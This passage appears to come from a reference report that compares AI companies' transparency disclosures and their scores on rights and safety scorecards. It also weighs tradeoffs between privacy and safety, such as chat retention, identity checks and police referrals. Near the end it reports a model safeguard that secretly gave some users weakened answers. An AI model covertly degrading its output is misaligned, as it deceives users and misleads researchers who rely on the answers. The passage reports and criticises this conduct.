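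OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the latest figures, for January to June 2026: 620 non-content requests, 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests. The table compares them with figures for earlier half-years, taken from OpenAI's reports on early 2024, late 2024 and late 2025 and Anthropic's reports on early 2025 and late 2025. Figures in brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data.

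| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

The table omits OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2025, and its headline figures for 2026 include only requests received. Even with these gaps, the three kinds of request combined clearly grew, from 37 in the first half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026. The totals are still small, but a single content request can expose months of private conversation, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how much a government learned.

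In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65 per cent of non-content requests and Anthropic in response to 35 per cent. These rates don't show that Anthropic resists governments harder, because it received only 20 such requests and neither company's report explains why it provided nothing in the remaining cases. A company may have refused an overbroad request or had no data on the person, or the police may have withdrawn the request. OpenAI disclosed data in only one emergency case out of ten, and that figure is hard to interpret for the same reasons.

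Even the columns that look most alike can count different things. OpenAI's figure of 307 for non-content requests in late 2025 is the number of accounts whose data it disclosed. Anthropic's figure of 55 is apparently the number of accounts that officials asked about, since Anthropic also gives an account total for requests to preserve data, which involve no disclosure.

American law also limits what the companies can say about national-security requests. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 requests for the second half of 2025. Anthropic reports once a year after a one-year delay, and gave a range of 0 to 99 for 2024. Both ranges include zero, so a reader can't tell whether either company received any. RDR would still withhold the credit it gives for exact counts.

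Under a policy that took effect in January, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police the content of a user's conversations. It promises to notify users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. Anthropic makes a similar promise, and says it challenges or rejects overly broad requests and encourages officials to seek data directly from the customer.

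OpenAI's policy also covers government demands to remove content, which RDR treats as a separate subject. OpenAI wants these demands in writing, with a legal basis, and considers how complying would affect the human rights of the users concerned. Both companies' half-yearly reports cover only demands for data, so they do not show how often a government asked either company to restrict an account or stop a chatbot from discussing something.

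### Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, requires more detail. Companies it covers must regularly report on government orders, user complaints, moderation they carry out on their own initiative, and their use of automated tools. They fill in standard templates that break their actions down by type of violation and type of restriction, which is close to what RDR asks for in its draft.

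OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers EU users of five services in 2025: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, the catalogue of custom chatbots called GPTs, OpenAI's developer forum, and the first version of its video generator, Sora. OpenAI reported receiving no orders from EU countries under the DSA to remove illegal content or provide information. This is consistent with the 309 requests for user data in late 2025, which may have come from outside the EU or through other legal channels.

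Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers a shorter period, from May to December 2025, and less of the service, because it includes only the Claude.ai features that Anthropic considers subject to the law. The overview does not list those features, but it mentions that Anthropic directs its outside search provider to block web addresses that contain illegal material. Anthropic also notes that the templates are "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai".

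The difference in scope makes a direct comparison misleading. OpenAI includes ChatGPT itself, so it would probably report more violations than Anthropic even if users of the two chatbots behaved the same way.

The categories can also mislead. OpenAI sometimes warns a user before taking further action, and it records those warnings in the templates as suspensions of service, so the "suspension" column overstates how many people it locked out. When OpenAI takes more than one action against the same piece of content, it counts each separately, so actions can outnumber the items that broke the rules. OpenAI discloses both points in its cover letter and warns that figures may not be comparable between services or periods.

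Still, the law has produced information that OpenAI's main transparency page lacks. That page has no count of banned accounts or appeals, although OpenAI records account restrictions and complaints about its decisions for the EU report. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), published under the state's privacy rules, shows that users worldwide made 1,633,986 requests for copies of their data in 2024 and that OpenAI denied 534 of them. Since OpenAI can count those denials, it could presumably count its bans outside Europe as well.

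### Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek

Comparable figures for other companies' chatbots are hard to find, partly because Google and Meta run many services, and a company-wide total doesn't show how many bans or government requests involved an AI product. For example, according to the news story *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, Google publishes how many child-safety reports it makes but not what share are related to AI.

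The FMTI offers some indirect evidence, since one of its five questions on rules for users is about enforcement statistics. Wan and colleagues found that only Anthropic satisfied all five. Meta satisfied only the two that every company satisfied, and neither is about statistics. The totals for Google, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek do not show which questions each company failed. The results are a year old, so Meta or any of these four may have started publishing such figures since.

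### Six questions scored for Anthropic and OpenAI

The scores below are this reference's own illustration and were not assigned by RDR. Five of the six questions come from the October 2023 draft, and the sixth comes from the main index, which RDR planned to use for government requests. Each answer earns RDR's usual 100, 50 or 0 points. The scoring follows RDR's practice of judging a company by its home market, so the EU reports do not count at first.

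| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company disclose what users may not do? | 100 | 100 | Both publish a usage policy |
| Does it publish the number of appeals and the percentage it granted? | 100 | 0 | Anthropic gives both counts needed for the percentage; OpenAI's transparency page has neither |
| Does it publish how often it restricted content, for each method it uses? | 0 | 0 | Neither transparency page has a count of refused prompts |
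| Does it publish how often it restricted accounts, for each method it uses? | 50 | 0 | Anthropic counts bans but not warnings or temporary suspensions; OpenAI's page has no such counts |
| Does it break account restrictions down by the rule violated? | 0 | 0 | Anthropic gives one total; OpenAI gives none |
| Does it publish how many government requests for user data it complied with? | 100 | 100 | Both did so for late 2025, by type of request |
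| Average | 58 | 33 | |

Some of these judgements are close. Anthropic publishes the number of successful appeals but leaves readers to work out the percentage. A strict scorer might give it only 50 for that, which would lower its average to 50. RDR would also average the questions within each indicator first, which would change the weights.

How a scorer treats the EU reports affects the scores far more. OpenAI reports EU restrictions and complaints by category. A scorer who accepted figures for one region as partial disclosure could give it 50 on each of the four questions where it now has a zero, which would double its average to 67. Anthropic could gain 50 on two questions and reach 75, depending on how fully its report covers them. The gap between the companies would shrink from 25 points to 8 without either disclosing anything new.

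The choice of questions also favours Anthropic, because four of the six are about enforcement data and Anthropic publishes more of it. A question about how companies handle government demands to remove content would have earned OpenAI credit for its written policy.

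## How the same companies rank

Google and Meta are the only companies with a published score on all four scorecards: the RDR Index of 2025, the FLI Index of July 2026, SaferAI's ratings and the FMTI of 2025. X is a third if it counts as the same company as xAI. The RDR Index shares so few companies with the safety ratings that the rankings can't show whether companies that respect users' rights also manage severe risks well. The correlations range from weak to strong and depend heavily on which companies are on both lists.

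### The published scores

The table lists every company with at least two scores. A dash means that the publisher did not score the company.

| Company | RDR 2025 | FLI July 2026 | SaferAI | FMTI 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | – | 18% | – |
| Google | 49% | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 47% | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 31 |
| X / xAI | 40% | 0.65 (F) | 16% | 14 |
| Alibaba | 33% | 0.87 (D-) | – | 26 |
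| Amazon | 27% | – | 18% | 39 |
| Anthropic | – | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | – | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.47 (F) | – | 32 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | – | 18 |

Another 18 companies appear on one scorecard only:

- RDR: Apple and Kakao (44%), ByteDance (43%), Yandex (37%), Baidu (33%), Tencent (30%), Samsung (28%) and the Russian social network VK (27%).
- FLI: Z.ai (0.88).
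- SaferAI: G42 (24%), NVIDIA (16%), the American start-up Magic (11%), the South Korean company Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).
- FMTI: IBM (95), Writer (72), AI21 Labs (66) and Midjourney (14).

The RDR scores come from Ranking Digital Rights' Data Explorer, the FLI scores from the Future of Life Institute's July report, and the SaferAI scores from Stelling and colleagues. AIGazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* lists each company's FMTI total. The 13 totals add up to 529, an average of 40.69, which matches the average Wan and colleagues report.

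Microsoft and Amazon are missing from the FLI Index because the institute picks companies mainly by how their models rank on a leaderboard. SaferAI can't score Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai because they have no safety framework. Microsoft, Apple and Baidu declined to take part in the FMTI, and Z.ai did not reply.

### Which companies count as the same

RDR scores Alphabet, whereas the two safety ratings cover only its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Because Alphabet controls DeepMind, comparing the results makes sense if the question is about Alphabet as a whole. The same applies to Alibaba, which RDR scores as a group and the FLI panel grades only as Alibaba Cloud.

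X and xAI are harder to match. When RDR stopped collecting evidence in August 2024, they were separate companies that Elon Musk controlled. xAI bought X in March 2025 and has since changed its name to SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). RDR's score for X therefore describes the social network before the merger, and any result that depends on this match is worth rechecking without it.

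The evidence also comes from different periods. The FMTI covers companies' flagship models as of May 2025, and SaferAI's score for Anthropic is based on a framework from the same month. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 2026, which was 22 months after RDR's cut-off.

### RDR and the FLI Index

Four companies are on both lists if we accept all three matches. RDR ranks them Alphabet, Meta, X, Alibaba. The FLI order is the same except that Alibaba Cloud is ahead of xAI, and the rank correlation is 0.80.

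A correlation that high could easily arise by chance. Four companies can be ranked in 24 different orders. One matches RDR's order exactly and three others differ from it only by swapping two neighbours, so a random order would give a correlation of 0.80 or higher one time in six. Leaving out X and xAI makes the agreement perfect, but a random order of three companies would also match perfectly one time in six.

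Earlier FLI editions are closer in date to RDR's evidence:

| Scorecard | Order of the shared companies | Correlation with RDR |
|---|---|---|
| RDR, April 2025 | Alphabet, Meta, X, Alibaba | |
| FLI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta | 0.50 |
| FLI, December 2025 | Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Alibaba Cloud | 0.80 |
| FLI, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI | 0.80 |

The correlation is the same for the last two editions, but the pair of companies that did not fit changed from Meta and xAI in December to xAI and Alibaba Cloud in July. The first FLI edition came out in November 2024, three months after RDR's cut-off, and Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported that the other companies barely passed. Meta was thus at the bottom of the safety ranking at about the time it was near the top of RDR's. If the two scorecards measured the same quality,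 they should agree best when their evidence comes from the same period, but there is no sign of that here.

### RDR and SaferAI

SaferAI ranks RDR's top three companies in reverse order, with Meta at 21 per cent, Google DeepMind at 20 and Microsoft at 18. The reversal deserves little weight, because only three points separate the highest and lowest of the three on each scorecard, and a random ordering of three companies would produce it one time in six.

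Adding Amazon and X brings the number of shared companies to five and gives a correlation of 0.31. That figure is unstable because Microsoft and Amazon have the same rounded score from SaferAI. Microsoft averages 18.25 across SaferAI's four dimensions and Amazon averages 17.75, but rounding could account for that gap. If Microsoft is ahead, the correlation rises to 0.50, and if Amazon is ahead, it falls to 0.10.

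### Safety raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

A mismatch between a rights index and a safety rating means little if safety raters also disagree with one another. SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, but the FLI panel has ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta in every edition since July 2025. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues say the difference arises because they assessed only frameworks. On their reading, Meta's framework commits more firmly to modeling how a risk could lead to harm and to monitoring AI systems after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They conclude that the ratings complement each other because each measures a different part of safety practice.

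One of the FLI Index's six domains also covers only frameworks, which allows a partial check. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave both Google DeepMind and Meta a D+ in that domain, although Google DeepMind was far ahead overall. This fits SaferAI's explanation, since Google DeepMind's lead came from the other five domains. By July 2026 Google DeepMind was also ahead on frameworks, with a C to Meta's C-. It had by then updated its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, so SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute were no longer rating the same text.

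SaferAI and the FLI reviewers also agree on more than the rankings suggest. SaferAI gave Meta the highest score of the twelve companies for modelling risks, at 41 per cent, and the FLI reviewers also praised its "strong threat modeling", though they thought its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. Meta's lead in SaferAI's ratings is also small, at less than a point when calculated from the dimension scores. SaferAI scores each criterion in steps of at least 10 points, so two careful scorers could easily put the companies in opposite orders.

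### The FMTI and the FLI Index

The FMTI and the FLI Index share eight companies, the largest overlap of any pair. To calculate the rank correlation, we rank the eight companies on each list and square the difference between each company's two ranks.

| Company | FLI rank | FMTI rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
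| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 18 |

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (8 × (8² − 1)) = 1 − 108 ÷ 504 = 0.79

Agreement this close would occur by chance only about one time in 70. With the July 2025 FLI edition, which is closer in date to the FMTI's evidence, six shared companies remain and the correlation is 0.71.

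DeepSeek accounts for half the total of 18, and without it the correlation would be 0.93. It earned FMTI points for describing the hardware and time used to train its model, which the FLI Index does not cover, while the FLI panel marked it down heavily for lacking a safety framework.

The agreement holds only among developers of leading models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the most transparent of these eight companies. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* argues that developers have become less willing to explain how they build models as the models have become more valuable. Among the eight, the reverse of its title is closer to the truth. The title fits only if we compare them with IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which have the three highest FMTI scores but no FLI grade. If the panel graded those three below Mistral, the correlation between the two scorecards would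 turn negative.

### All six pairs

| Pair | Shared companies | Rank correlation | Luck would do as well about |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 | 1 time in 24 |
| RDR and FLI | 4 | 0.80 | 1 time in 6 |
| FLI and FMTI | 8 | 0.79 | 1 time in 70 |
| SaferAI and FMTI | 6 | 0.54 | 1 time in 7 |
| RDR and SaferAI | 5 | 0.31 | 1 time in 3 |
| RDR and FMTI | 5 | 0.30 | 1 time in 3 |

RDR's rankings seem to match the FLI Index well and SaferAI poorly, even though the FLI and SaferAI rankings closely match each other. This is mostly because the comparisons include different companies. All three scorecards cover Google, Meta and X or xAI, and their rankings of those three differ only in that SaferAI scores Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. RDR's weak correlation with SaferAI comes largely from Microsoft and Amazon, which the FLI panel did not grade.

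The FLI Index and SaferAI match closely, but they are also not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's evidence on frameworks. RDR's weak correlation with the FMTI is more surprising. Both mainly score disclosure, so if openness were a single quality, their correlation should be among the strongest. It is weak mainly because of Amazon, which ranks last of the five companies on RDR and second on the FMTI. Without Amazon, the correlation would be 0.80.

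### X and xAI

On a like-for-like comparison, X lost 14.62 points between RDR's 2022 and 2025 editions, the largest fall in the index's history. Its published score fell slightly more, from 56 to 40 per cent, and X dropped from first place to seventh.

Ranking Digital Rights attributes the fall mainly to governance and to the suspension of X's transparency reports. After Musk took X private, the company stopped disclosing who oversees human rights and whether it consults the people its policies affect. It also took down many of the reports Twitter had issued since 2011. X still had the highest score of all 14 companies for its handling of user data and the control it gives users, which kept it above the median.

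xAI fell from fourth of eight companies in the FLI Index of December 2025 to seventh of nine in July 2026, and its score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65. Compared with July 2025, it had lower grades in four of the six domains and a slightly higher one in risk assessment. The FLI reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure in xAI's framework that ties a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

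Part of the drop may come from changes to the index. The July edition added an indicator on serious incidents, and the reports about Grok's sexual images weighed heavily in the Current Harms domain, where xAI went from a D+ in July 2025 to an F. But even if xAI had kept the D+, its overall score would have stayed well below Meta's.

One possible explanation for both declines is that the same owner treats public commitments as optional, whatever their subject. One detail in Stelling and colleagues supports this. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, no longer had those thresholds. X's removal of old transparency reports similarly took away information that outsiders could have used to check on the company.

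However, the declines happened at different times. X fell before August 2024, but xAI was still fourth on the FLI Index more than a year later. Predictions of xAI's safety grade based on X's RDR score would have been wrong twice before they were right.

### Alibaba

Alibaba improved more than any other company in RDR's 2025 edition, from 26 to 33 per cent, but it still had the lowest RDR score of the four companies that are also in the FLI Index. The FLI panel gave Alibaba Cloud a D- in both December 2025 and July 2026, though its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87.

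The two publishers' findings clash most directly on whistleblowing. Ranking Digital Rights lists a new employee whistleblower programme among the reasons for Alibaba's better governance score, while the Future of Life Institute says Alibaba Cloud has no clear whistleblowing channel. Both could be right, because a programme at the parent company may not cover the cloud business or concerns about AI safety. Alternatively, the institute's staff may have overlooked the programme. They gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same three recommendations in the same words, which suggests that they did not tailor the advice to Alibaba. The panel did know of a report that Alibaba had retaliated against an employee who reported a sexual assault, so it had reason to doubt any policy Alibaba had.

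Alibaba's total is low on both scorecards, but it does better on topics closer to AI and beats Meta in an area of each. It was the first Chinese company to describe in detail how its main algorithms work and came second to ByteDance in RDR's algorithmic transparency scores, with 36 per cent against Meta's 27, according to Altiorem's summary of the results. The FLI panel thought Alibaba Cloud's models did better than expected on safety benchmarks and gave the company a C- for Current Harms, above Meta's D-.

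### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft leads the RDR Index with 50 per cent, and Amazon shares last place with VK at 27 per cent. SaferAI gives Microsoft and Amazon the same score, 18 per cent, which is the median of its twelve companies. The two also score within five points of each other on each of SaferAI's four dimensions.

Amazon's low RDR score comes partly from missing disclosures that matter little to a safety rater. For example, it published a report on government requests for information in 2024 but did not explain how it handles demands to restrict content or accounts. An AI developer could say nothing about such demands and still write a good framework for biological risks.

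Adding the two companies to the FLI Index could greatly change its apparent agreement with RDR. If the panel gave them equal scores between those of Meta and Alibaba Cloud, roughly in line with SaferAI's ratings, the correlation would fall from 0.80 to 0.46. Microsoft, RDR's top company, would probably not have ranked near the top of the FLI Index. AI Lab Watch, one of the few broad safety ratings to cover Microsoft, gave it zero for sharing information about risks and 1 per cent for planning.

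### Meta's scores moved in different directions

Meta's RDR score rose by only 0.9 points between 2022 and 2025. Its FMTI score fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025. Its FLI Index grade rose from an F in November 2024 to a D+ in July 2026, after the company published a more detailed framework and extended its rewards for finding flaws to cover catastrophic risks.

The size of each change is uncertain because the periods overlap only partly and both the FMTI and the FLI Index changed some of their questions. Still, Meta became less open about how it builds its models, while the FLI panel saw progress in how it manages the models' risks. A single corporate responsibility score that averaged the two would have shown little change.

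### Size, cooperation and home-country law

Scorecards could agree for reasons unrelated to rights or safety. One is company size, since large companies can afford staff to write the documents that earn points.

Company size explains little of the difference in published scores. Amazon, one of the world's largest companies, is tied for last on RDR, where the much smaller Kakao ties with Apple. Writer and AI21 Labs, both small, outscore Google by at least 25 points on the FMTI. Having the staff to publish more probably helps a company's score, but many companies that have the resources to publish more do not.

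Willingness to cooperate with raters is a more plausible explanation for the correlation. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in its July 2026 index. Four of them are also on the FMTI, and the two scorecards correlate at 0.80 among those four, compared with zero among the four shared companies that did not answer. The groups are so small that the exact figures mean little, but much of the 0.79 correlation across all eight companies seems to come from the gap between those that cooperate with safety raters and those that do not.

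Engagement may raise a company's score, but it is equally plausible that companies with something good to report are more willing to answer. Anthropic wrote no report for the FMTI and still came first of the eight, so cooperation with a particular publisher can't fully explain the scores.

Some companies also cooperate with one index but not another. Access Now wrote to the 14 companies about their RDR results in 2025, and only Meta and Microsoft had replied by October 20. Google had not replied, although it wrote a report for the FMTI and answered the FLI survey. Microsoft gave Access Now a detailed answer but declined to take part in the FMTI. Meta cooperated with all three and got middling or poor scores from each.

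National law affects some scores. Ranking Digital Rights attributes the Chinese companies' progress to a regulatory crackdown at home and pressure from international investors in *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). The Future of Life Institute noted in December 2025 that Chinese rules on labelling content and reporting incidents give Chinese developers a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. Yet Chinese companies average lower than American ones on both scorecards, with 35 per cent against 43 per cent on the RDR Index and 0.74 against 1.78 on the FLI Index.

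Two scorecards that both favour American companies will tend to agree, whatever else they measure. Comparing companies within a single country can check for this. The FLI Index and the FMTI correlate at 0.90 across the five American companies they both cover, higher than across the full group of eight, so nationality does not create that agreement. RDR and the FLI Index put Alphabet, Meta and X/xAI in the same order and differ only on where Alibaba ranks. Three companies are too few to show whether RDR and the FLI Index would agree across the American industry.

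## Practices that one scorecard rewards and the other penalises

Few practices clearly raise a company's score on one kind of scorecard and lower it on the other. Identity checks and encryption of stored chats come closest. In most other likely cases, the publishers assess different parts of a practice, so a company can satisfy both. The table compares the indicators of Ranking Digital Rights with those of the Future of Life Institute. The institute's indicators are broad, so its panel could reward some practices that no indicator names.

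| Practice | RDR Index | FLI Index | Where the conflict lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping chats to catch misuse | Collect only what the service needs (P3a), state how long data is kept (P6), encrypt private content (P16) | Continuous monitoring (Risk Treatment) | In the practice for encryption, in the wording for the rest |
| Checking identity | Do not require identification (F11) | Not named, but could count as a safeguard (Risk Treatment) | In the practice |
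| Reporting users to police | Disclose sharing with governments (P4) | Response to serious incidents (Major Safety Incidents & Response) | In the practice, though neither scores it directly |
| Hiding safeguards | Explain enforcement (F3a), notify users (F8) | Effective safeguards (Risk Treatment), published rules for model behaviour (Information Sharing) | In the practice, but small |
| Dealing with governments | Disclose demands and resist overbroad ones (F5a, F6, P10a, P11a) | Tell governments about serious incidents (Information Sharing) | Mostly in appearance |
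| Releasing model weights | No indicator | One indicator against, one in favour (both in Current Harms) | Within each family |

### Keeping chats to catch misuse

When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026, it began keeping business customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the rule overrode existing zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic had promised not to keep this material. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that some companies, including Microsoft, restricted their own use of the model.

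Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the rule exists because sophisticated misuse can spread many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then deletes it can miss the pattern. For example, one account might ask how a login page handles errors, and another how to disguise where traffic comes from. Either request could come from an honest security tester, but together they could look like preparation for an attack. Stolen passwords are also easier to detect when a company can compare an account's behaviour over time.

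An FLI panellist could give credit for this data retention under Risk Treatment, which covers continuous monitoring. RDR does not automatically penalise it, and P6 gives credit for disclosing how long a company keeps each type of information. Anthropic's *Covered Models* discloses this for these models. Anthropic keeps the data for at least 30 days and then deletes it, unless a safety investigation or the law requires more time.

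P3a is harder to satisfy. For full credit, a company must state that it collects only what is "directly relevant and necessary to accomplish the purpose of its service". Keeping chats for a month may qualify if that purpose includes preventing misuse, but probably doesn't if the purpose is only to answer questions. RDR's guidance does not settle this, so this part of the conflict depends on how a scorer interprets the service's purpose.

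The two scorecards conflict over encryption, and better wording would not resolve this. Companies earn credit under P16 for letting users protect private content with end-to-end encryption, and more if it is on by default. A chatbot company has to read a prompt to answer it, but it could encrypt the stored chat history with a key that only the user holds. The company could then no longer search a month of chats for signs of an attack. Doing this for all users would raise its P16 score but give a safety panel a reason to lower its monitoring grade.

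### Checking who users are

In F11, RDR opposes checks that tie an account to a person's offline identity, whether through a government document or a credit card. It reasons that anonymity protects people who criticise their government or face persecution for their religion or sexual orientation. RDR makes exceptions for paid features and for phone numbers that a service needs to function.

None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators requires identity checks. But Anthropic offers its Mythos models, which lack some of Fable's safeguards, only to partners it has approved, and a panellist could reasonably treat that vetting as a safeguard. Identity checks could also make bans more effective. The institute describes how OpenAI banned the account of a future mass shooter, who then opened a second account that OpenAI failed to detect.

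The conflict comes from the practice itself, because a check that links a banned user's second account to the first also links every other user's chats to a name, which a government can then demand.

A company can reduce the conflict by checking identity only for its most dangerous models. It would keep its F11 credit for a free chatbot that anyone can use without identification, and vet only the few organisations that need the dangerous models. But this would do little about a person planning violence, because an ordinary chatbot may be all they need.

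### Reporting dangerous users to the police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account about eight months earlier, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported, but had not told the police.

OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered referring it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI's threshold required. About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. The firm also says OpenAI defended a high threshold by arguing that frequent referrals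 could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced.

That defence is a serious one because very few users are planning an attack. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning one. A detector that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the other users would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Human reviewers can remove many of the mistakes, but if the threshold is low enough to catch nearly every attacker, police will also go to the homes of people who were writing a novel or venting.

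After the shooting, OpenAI changed its policy. It said the new policy would have sent the shooter's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The Future of Life Institute adds that OpenAI made its referral criteria more flexible, brought in mental-health experts and promised Canadian police a direct contact.

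The FLI Index includes the case under Major Safety Incidents & Response, where panellists can judge both the original decision and the later changes. RDR's questions mostly don't cover it. P10a and P11a concern government demands, not reports that a company volunteers, so a company could refer thousands of users to the police without adding to its published count of government requests. P4 gives a company credit for disclosing that it may share user information with governments, however often it does so.

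OpenAI wrote its January 2026 user-data policy for officials who request data, so it gives little guidance on when the company should approach the police itself. The policy's emergency exception to notifying users is hard to avoid, because a warning could prompt a violent person to act sooner.

Reporting child sexual abuse material is simpler than reporting threats of violence because American law requires it. Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). OpenAI chose its own threshold for reporting threats of violence. Raising any such threshold means that fewer innocent people are reported but more attackers are missed. Neither scorecard has a question about where a company sets its threshold.

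### Safeguards that users cannot see

Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that gave some users worse answers to requests about building advanced AI models, without telling them (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. For risky requests about cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, Fable openly passed the user to a weaker model.

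Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in the model's 319-page system card, where researchers soon found it. Some were angry at the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself, since Anthropic could still use its best model for the work it was hindering elsewhere. Notifying users of the restriction would not address his objection.

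A day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer legitimate requests, and Anthropic chose it to release the model quickly. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

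The argument for secrecy has some merit. Someone who tries 100 versions of a forbidden request and sees which five get through can work out what those five have in common. If the model instead answers all 100 but secretly weakens 95 of them, the person has to test every answer to learn the same thing.

But secrecy also harms people with legitimate reasons to ask. A researcher who does not know that an answer is deliberately weak may build on it, or conclude that the model is less capable than it is. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-safety" as well as anti-science. An FLI panellist could also have marked Anthropic down on safety for the hidden safeguard, because the index gives credit for supporting outside safety research and for publishing how a model should behave.

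RDR wrote F8 for posts and accounts, so a weakened answer does not fit it exactly, but the same reasoning applies because F8 gives credit for telling people about a restriction and explaining why. The system card might earn partial credit under F3a for explaining how Anthropic enforces its rules, but it did not notify the person receiving the answer.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that, under the change, flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and developers using Fable through its API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction partly for national-security reasons, as it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

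The software engineer Addy Osmani distinguishes between keeping secret how a safeguard works and hiding that it has acted. A company can tell a user "this request went to another model" without publishing the detection rules. This resolves most of the conflict, but each notice still gives an attacker a little information. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives, so the users who began receiving notices may also have had more legitimate requests blocked.

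### What governments learn and what they order

The two kinds of scorecard seem to treat governments in opposite ways. The Future of Life Institute credits companies for reporting serious incidents to governments, and wants OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Ranking Digital Rights treats governments largely as a source of pressure, and wants companies to disclose government demands and resist overbroad ones.

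Much of this conflict is avoidable because the two scorecards mainly concern different information. A safety rater mainly wants officials to know about a company's models, such as a failed safeguard or a dangerous capability, while RDR wants to protect information about users. A company can report that its model helped someone write malware without naming the person, and still require a warrant before it hands over the chats. The two aims do conflict when the incident is the user's own conduct, as at Tumbler Ridge.

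The FLI Index also treats some government uses of AI as a danger. Its indicator on military use covers targeting, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal would probably count in Anthropic's favour on both kinds of scorecard, even though the FLI panel criticised other parts of its military work.

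Chinese labelling rules are a harder case. In its evidence, the institute credits Chinese developers for watermarks because a 2025 national standard requires labels on AI-generated content. The hidden label in each file includes the provider's name or code and a unique content number, and a separate regulation requires providers to keep logs. A visible label helps viewers without threatening anyone's anonymity, but the unique number and the logs together could help an official trace a file to the person who made it, which is the danger F11 addresses.

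#### The order of June 12, 2026

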